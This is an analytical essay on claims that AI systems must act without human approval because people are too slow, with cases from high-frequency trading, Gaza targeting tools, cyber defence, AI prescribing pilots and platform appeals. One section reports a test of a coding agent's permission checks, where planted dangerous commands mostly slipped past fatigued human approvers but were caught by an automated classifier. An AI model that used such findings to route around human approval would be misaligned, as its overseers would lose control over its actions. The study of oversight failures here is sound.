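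## Claims that AI must act alone because people are too slow

Companies and armies sometimes justify letting AI systems act with little human approval by saying that people can't keep up. No one has made a representative count of these claims, so a few prominent ones can't show how often this is true. But the staffing test can show in each case whether people react too slowly or have too much work.

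### Share trading in microseconds

In some kinds of share trading, people are too slow. When a US share index moves in Chicago, offers to trade related shares elsewhere are briefly out of date. Some traders rush to accept those offers while the traders who posted them rush to cancel.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured trading races using nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The study's widest definition of a race covered three milliseconds, whereas a person takes about 131 milliseconds just to notice a flash on a screen.

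A firm couldn't win these trading races by hiring more people, because people are too slow. It could afford the wages. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day worth about £2 each, so a person who could win them all would make more than £1,000 a day from one share.

Exchanges could remove this deadline. It exists because they handle orders one at a time in order of arrival, a practice that dates from when people did the trading. In a "frequent batch auction", an exchange would instead collect orders for a short interval and match them together, so arriving a few microseconds early would gain a trader nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. This cost is roughly what investors lose to the gap between buying and selling prices. People would still be too slow to compete in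 an auction held every second, but computers would have to compete on price instead of speed.

Exchanges already stop trading when prices fall sharply. On 6 November 2026 the Korea Exchange halted its main market for 20 minutes after the index dropped more than 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). It was the tenth such halt of the year. Soon after trading resumed, the exchange also curbed program trading, in which computers place orders, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026).

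In the US, a market fall of 7% or 13% usually stops trading for 15 minutes and a fall of 20% ends it for the day, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. The article quotes Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, as writing that the pause gives investors "time to absorb information". A person can read about 3,600 words in 15 minutes.

Some trading halts are too short for a person to take in much news. When US share prices collapsed in May 2010, an automatic pause stopped trading in one major futures contract for five seconds, according to CME Group (2010), which runs the market. The pause let traders place new orders.

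### Target lists in Gaza

A missile-defence crew must decide in the short time before the missile arrives, but an army choosing what to attack often has much longer. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes two tools the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups.

Senior officers have said the benefit is speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army's targeting directorate processed data "faster and more effectively than any human", according to *AI In Warfare for Better or Worse*, a page by the advocacy group AFSI. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 wrote of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

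The figures they and others give are mostly about output. Kochavi said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system had produced 100 in one day, according to The Jewish Press (2024). In 2022 he had said the army now produced as many targets in a month as it once had in a year (JNS, *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’*). That is a 12-fold increase, whereas 100 targets every day would be a 730-fold increase, so the day with 100 was probably a peak.

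Tal Mimran, a lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). At that rate, each target takes 60 to 120 days of one officer's work, so producing 100 targets a day would take 6,000 to 12,000 officers, but the directorate had hundreds of soldiers and analysts.

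Much of this work had no short deadline. The army created the directorate to build a "bank" of targets before a war started, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI. During the war that began in October 2023, the bank ran low and AI helped refill it, which let the bombing continue without a break, according to a Washington Post report in the NZ Herald. The army needed more targets per day to keep up a pace that its commanders had chosen.

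Some strikes have to happen quickly. Human Rights Watch describes a tool, "Where's Daddy?", which is meant to show when a marked person is at a particular place. That person may leave within the hour, but analysts could have spent days beforehand deciding whether the person was a fighter.

### Twenty seconds per person

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. In the extract in Longreads (2024), one said that people served only as a "rubber stamp". Fortune (2024) reports that officers spent only seconds on each name because the list was so long, with as many as 37,000 people on it.

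The hurry came from the length of the list, not from a limit on how quickly a person could assess one name. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 300 analysts would need about 15 eight-hour days, though the army may not have had 300 analysts to spare, and many cases would need far more than an hour.

According to Ynet, the sources also said the army had checked a random sample and found Lavender to be 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were marked wrongly. Checking that a target was male would not show whether he was a civilian.

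RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried checks to pressure to produce many targets, fatigue, and a tendency to trust the machine. An officer quoted by Ynet said, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets".

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) called the claim that the tools select targets autonomously "completely false". It says an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide on each strike. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources.

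RUSI notes that outsiders can't fully check the competing accounts without access to the IDF's systems. If the IDF's description is right, these tools don't act alone. The IDF also justifies them by volume, saying that analysts have to work through large amounts of intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. On either account, the tools mainly increased the number of targets produced, not the speed of reaction.

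### Cyberattacks that spread in minutes

Defenders against cyberattacks have a better case for speed. An attacker who breaks into one computer usually tries to move to others on the same network. In 2025 this took criminals 29 minutes on average and 27 seconds at the fastest, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). The company calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. "Security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win", said Adam Meyers, one of its executives. CrowdStrike has an interest in this conclusion because it sells software that it promises will work at this speed.

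An older industry rule gave defenders one minute to detect an attack, 10 to investigate it and 60 to repair the damage. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* says the rule is obsolete. But an analyst who kept to it would finish investigating after 11 minutes and still have 18 minutes to stop an average attack from spreading. The repairs could wait if the analyst first disconnected the infected computer.

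Adding staff would not help against a 27-second attack, because an analyst would barely have time to read the alert. An average of 29 minutes doesn't show how many attacks are that fast. Attackers can also do harm before they spread. In one intrusion CrowdStrike describes, they began copying data out within four minutes.

As with banks' fraud alerts, there can be more alerts than analysts can check. Suppose a company gets 2,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate. Fourteen analysts working eight-hour shifts can investigate only about a third of them. A real attack may go unnoticed for hours and succeed in that time, even though an available analyst could have investigated the alert in ten minutes.

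Containing an attack and investigating it also have different deadlines. Software can take only seconds to stop the attack from spreading, for example by disconnecting a laptop. Once the laptop is offline, the investigation into how the attacker got in and what they took can continue for days.

Whether software should disconnect a machine without human approval depends on the cost of a false alarm, just as the cut-off for refusing a card payment depends on the cost of a false decline. Suppose a spreading attack costs $100,000. If disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs $10 in lost work, software should do it whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.01%. If disconnecting a hospital's records server by mistake costs $50,000, the chance must be above 33%. The speed of attacks is therefore a good reason to let software disconnect laptops, a much weaker reason to let it disconnect the hospital's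 server, and no reason to leave the investigation to it.

### Software agents that ask permission

Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, originally asked its user to approve every file change and command. Its maker, Anthropic, wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that with so many requests "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action instead and blocks those it rates as dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

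Most of these approvals have no deadline. An agent that needs approval to delete a folder can wait until the developer returns from lunch, although the task will take longer. The burden comes from the number of requests, which Anthropic puts at dozens or hundreds a day. At ten seconds each, 200 requests take 33 minutes, not counting the time a developer needs to get back to other work after each interruption.

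One person can also run several agents at once if they work without supervision. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time", he said. If four sessions each made 200 requests, he would spend more than two hours a day approving them.

Many users had already stopped checking carefully, or at all. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. That approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they were much more willing to object to a whole plan than to a single command. Some of those rejections may have been about taste rather than safety.

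Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The results were:

| Check | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 (89%) |
| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |

Adding the testers' approval to auto mode would therefore have caught only six more commands. The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had enough time to read each command, so the decline looks like a result of fatigue or habit, not slow reactions.

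The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Twice as much code to review

Even if developers don't approve each command, someone may still have to review the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

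| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |

AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 to 2.09, depending on how much of the company-wide growth it caused.

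The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before the target, of which people reviewed 89, there were 310 at the end, of which people reviewed about 211. People reviewed more than twice as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed still rose from 11 to 99.

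The company in the study set a deadline for doubling its output, and its reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra volume. Nothing in the study suggests that these reviews had to happen within seconds. To keep reviewing 89% of pull requests, people would have had to review 276 of the 310, about 31% more than they did. The company could have hired more reviewers or assigned more developers to review, though it would have given up some of the extra output.

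The change may have done little harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure can miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, and those problems may take years to appear.

Human review is often missing elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

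### When rivals automate

The best reply to the argument that most of these deadlines are a choice is that competition can force them on firms. As in the earlier example of two lenders, a firm that automates can push its rivals to automate too, and they may then have to react faster than people can.

In share trading, competition from computers left people less time to act. People handled most financial trades as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s, according to Aquilina and colleagues. Once some traders had fast computers, anyone who left an out-of-date offer open for a few seconds could lose money to them. A trading firm that went back to human traders would still lose these races to trade first, even if everyone agreed that the races were wasteful.

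Cyber defenders are in a similar position. Criminals choose how quickly to attack, so the deadline could in principle be longer, but no law or industry agreement will persuade them to wait. Defenders can no more extend the deadline than they could if it were set by physics.

Competition creates a short deadline for an individual decision only when acting first decides the result. A software company that reviews all its code may lose customers to a cheaper rival over several years, but it still has an hour to review each change. Suppose two companies each spend $10 million a year on development, including $1 million on human review. If one stops reviewing and cuts its prices by $1 million in total, the other may eventually have to do the same because of what review costs, even though its reviewers are fast enough.

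This distinction may not matter much to a company about to go bankrupt, but it matters more to a regulator. If every company had to have people review its code, none could undercut the others by skipping the review, and the reviewers would have enough time. The same rule would be useless against a 27-second cyberattack, because the attacker wouldn't follow it.

War can involve both short deadlines and a high volume of decisions. If an enemy can find and hit a vehicle within minutes, an army has only minutes to move it. Producing more targets can matter even when no single target is urgent, because fighters move and old intelligence becomes useless. But Israeli officers described pressure from their own side's demand for more targets, not from an enemy choosing targets faster.

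Competing armies would also find it harder than competing traders to slow down together. An exchange can impose a halt or a batch auction on everyone who uses it and can see whether they comply. Opposing armies have no equivalent body, and neither side can easily check how long the other's officers spend on a decision.

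## Keeping people involved when volume is the obstacle

If staff could decide any one case but not all of them, an organisation can still have them decide some. It usually sends them the cases in which the software's confidence is lowest, so nobody reviews the decisions that the software gets wrong with high confidence. It can find some of these mistakes by checking decisions at random or by letting people appeal. It can also accept fewer cases, so that staff can review a larger share.

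### How many decisions to check

Suppose software gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. The chance that the auditor finds no mistakes is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

When a sample of *n* decisions contains no errors, a high error rate is hard to believe. The highest rate that would still produce such a sample 5% of the time is about 3/*n*, as long as that rate is small. An auditor who checks 300 decisions and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

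The sample needed for an audit doesn't grow with the total number of decisions, so auditing a high-volume system takes relatively little work. Checking a sample of 3,000 of the 178 million videos that TikTok's software removed in early 2026 would take 50 hours at a minute each, and finding no errors would put the error rate below 0.1%. Checking 3,000 videos in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 1,200 hours, less than one person's working year, and could reveal a problem in Greek that wouldn't show in the overall average.

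But 0.1% of 178 million is still 178,000 videos, and random checks often miss rare mistakes that do serious harm. Suppose a system writes 100,000 prescriptions a year and one in 10,000 is dangerous. An auditor who checks 300 has a 3% chance of seeing a dangerous one. They would have to check 30,000 to have a 95% chance.

Checking a fixed share of decisions has a similar weakness. If auditors check 10% of the prescriptions the system writes, on average nine dangerous ones will reach patients before the auditors see one, however rare such prescriptions are.

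### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to adults who haven't seen a doctor. The patient fills in a questionnaire, scans their face and gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026). The company says it wants to spare patients the cost of a dermatologist and the wait for an appointment. The obstacle to involving a doctor is therefore cost and a shortage of doctors, since mild acne can wait until one has time to look at the scan.

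Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors must approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, but the state's page gives the schedule above. To move to the next stage, the system needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

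The savings are large compared with the price, which starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor costs a hypothetical $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each review, the first stage, with two doctors, costs $15 per prescription. Having one doctor review a 10% sample costs an average of 75 cents per prescription.

The first two stages can't rule out rare harm. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of the next 500 does either, it could still be as high as 0.5%. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a better than even chance of getting through both stages.

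Utah relies on fixed rules to prevent the worst mistakes. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla's system can't prescribe pills, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. These rules probably improve safety more than the 10% sample does.

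The state has already had to correct the sample size in an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move on from full review after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medications. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have had 25 renewals. Even if all 25 were correct, the error rate in that group could still have been as high as 11%. With 250 correct renewals in a group, the upper limit is 1.2%.

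### Do reviewers catch mistakes or just agree?

In the first five months, the Doctronic reviewers agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so they didn't simply approve everything. The sample was small, though, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic.

A reviewer's objection doesn't prove that the software was wrong. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors who treat acne also disagree with each other 9% of the time, a human dermatologist's 91% agreement rate would fall short of Nolla's 95% target.

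The agreement rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes the doctors missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant mistakes, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, of which its testers caught only 13.6%. An auditor who catches a share *d* of mistakes can only conclude from a clean sample of *n* decisions that the error rate is below 3/(*nd*). If auditors caught the same share as those testers, 300 clean checks would put the limit at about 7% instead of 1%.

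Other evidence suggests that reviewers miss more when they have less time. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after some promotions. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Naito also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Looking up a reference takes about a minute, which suggests that the reviewers hadn't checked.

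An organisation with limited staff has to choose between a quick look at every decision and a careful look at a sample. In 100 hours, reviewers can spend 20 seconds on each of 18,000 decisions or ten minutes on each of 600. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, a quick look catches 14% of mistakes, and a careful one catches 90%. Reviewers would then correct about 25 of the 180 mistakes with quick looks, or about five with careful ones. But a reviewer with ten minutes can often work out why the software went wrong. If those five mistakes have the same cause, fixing that cause could prevent many more than 25 mistakes.

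### Appeals against platforms' decisions

Appeals let the people affected by decisions choose which ones are reviewed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, most online platforms must give users at least six months after a decision to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and platforms can't decide them by automated means alone.

A large platform with too many posts for people to review can still have people review every appeal. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026, two years after the law took full effect, users had contested 165 million moderation decisions and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. If those complaints arrived over two years and each took five minutes to review, about 3,800 full-time people could have handled them all.

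The 30% doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of decisions wrong, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 200 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 42 (21%) | 240 (12%) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 98 (1%) | 560 (7%) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
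| True error rate | 2% | 20% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes as platform A but has the same reversal rate. Dividing the reversals by all 10,000 removals would understate both platforms' error rates, because most people with a good case never appeal. The same is true of insurance refusals. To learn its true error rate, each platform would have to check a random sample of its removals.

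Users who lose a complaint can go to an outside body, whose decision isn't binding on the platform. According to Pingen, these bodies had reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, so Pingen's count must cover a shorter period or fewer kinds of case.

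Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* also shows how much a reversal rate depends on which cases it includes. When the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But in 72% of all its decisions, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Including these default decisions would raise the rate to 88%. Rates also varied by type of dispute, from 35% for suspended accounts to 63% for posts that a platform had refused to remove.

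The centre took 65 days on average. Getting an account back after two months can still help a user, but a post about an election will have lost most of its audience by then.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

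Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Signing refusals in batches without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did in the US, would probably not qualify.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could have denied making any decision, and the lender could have claimed human involvement because an employee had looked at the score.

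High volume can be a legal reason to automate. The same guidance gives the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and can't practically shortlist candidates without software. It is less clear whether a lender could claim that automation is necessary when it could hire enough people but doesn't want to pay them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would settle this in the lender's favour by letting organisations rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A lender would not have to show that its staff were too slow or too few, though applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The UK had already gone further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions with significant effects as long as people can contest them and get a human review.

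Letting people request a review after the decision takes much less staff time than reviewing every decision. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 100,000 people a year. At 20 minutes each, reviewing every refusal would take about 33,000 hours, or 19 full-time people. If 3% ask for a review, reviewing those cases would take 1,000 hours. But the lender can avoid most of those hours too by hiding the request form, so that few people ask.

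### Hiring against compound growth

All these methods get harder if the number of cases keeps growing quickly. Naito argues that hiring reviewers at a steady pace can't solve this problem. Let *r* be capacity divided by arriving work at the start. If work grows by a share *g* each year and the organisation adds a share *b* of its original capacity each year, the reviewers fall behind after *t* years, when

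(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *r*(1 + *bt*)

The left side compounds and the right side is a straight line, so the left side eventually overtakes it, however large *r* and *b* are. Suppose an office has 100 reviewers and enough work for 80:

| Growth in work | Reviewers hired each year | Reviewers fall behind after |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 20 | 2.3 years |
| 30% a year | 40 | 5.1 years |
| 15% a year | 20 | 8.9 years |

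Halving the growth rate helps much more here than doubling hiring. If the office hired nobody after the start and volume grew 30% a year, doubling its initial capacity would give it only 2.6 more years before volume exceeded capacity.

The proof is sound, but it assumes hiring at a steady pace. Naito also shows that capacity never falls behind if it compounds at least as fast as the work. A company that charges for each case can use the fees to hire in proportion, at least until it runs out of people to train. The argument is stronger for organisations with volunteers or a fixed budget. Work also can't grow by 30% a year forever, but a few years of that growth are enough to overwhelm an office.

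Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review, measured by features a computer can count. A patent application with 50 claims and 120 pages would use more of the limit than one with three claims and ten pages, and nobody would have to read either to apply the rule. Applicants who wanted to exceed the limit would have to wait. In a simulation, the limit postponed the overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. Naito assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, and most simulated runs lost the advantage if applicants learned to get around the limit within about six years.

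### Two papers a month

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has the problem that Naito describes. Volunteer moderators screen what people submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth was therefore about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the next two, which Boboris attributes partly to AI tools. At 40%, doubling the number of moderators would buy about two years.

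On 1 October 2026 arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it works out new rules and improves its moderation tools. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to look at those too.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only 1%. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the limit slowed the growth, because nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted without it.

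There are good reasons to doubt that the limit will do much, though. It applies to the person who submits a paper and not to every author, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. The number of submitters is also unlimited, and about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce October's total within the rules. Naito treats a limit per submitter as a way to slow the growth of work, but it can't stop that growth if AI keeps bringing in new authors.

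A limit can also exclude good work. Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the policy, moderators' time determines how much science appears each month. A productive researcher may have three sound papers ready and be able to post only two. But the third can go up next month or on another site, which is a fairly small drawback if the limit gives moderators time to read the others.

SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, instead limited submissions by subject. According to its director, Cohen (2026), it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators. The limit did not affect authors in other fields, but it excluded good and bad papers about AI alike.

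Limits on how much people can submit suit optional submissions much better than claims they have a right to make. An insurer that accepted only two claims a month from each patient would have less to review, but it would be refusing to pay for a third illness without reviewing the claim.
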